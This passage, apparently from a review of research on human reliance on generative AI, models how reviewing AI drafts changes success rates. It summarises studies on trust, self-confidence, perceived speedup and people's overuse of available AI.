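The comparison hypothesis also sets the machine against the person, but people who use generative AI often let it write a draft and then correct it. The junior developers came to trust the AI's output only once they had reviewed it. If a draft is good enough with probability *a*, and the person finds and fixes a share *v* of the bad ones without spoiling any good ones, the chance of a good result is:

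*a* + (1 − *a*)*v*

Suppose that the AI succeeds 80% of the time and a programmer working alone succeeds 85% of the time. The programmer would do worse by accepting the AI's drafts unchecked than by working alone. But if they can fix half of the bad drafts, checking raises the success rate to 90%, so using the AI becomes the better choice, even though they are right to trust themselves more. The choice therefore depends on three beliefs: trust in the AI, self-confidence, and confidence in evaluating the AI's output. Lee and colleagues measured the third, but most studies of relative trust have not. It may also be the hardest to get right, since 58 of the 319 respondents in Lee and colleagues' study described obstacles to inspecting the AI's answers, such as knowing too little about the subject.

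Reliance on AI also depends on time and effort. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), 1,237 participants accurately predicted how long simple tasks would take them alone but wrongly expected to be faster with AI. They did find the work less effortful with AI, which could be reason enough to use it.

Having AI available may itself increase its use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 33% of tasks but used it on 47% when it was available. On the easy versions, where they should have needed the least help, they predicted 20% but used it on 38%, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort.
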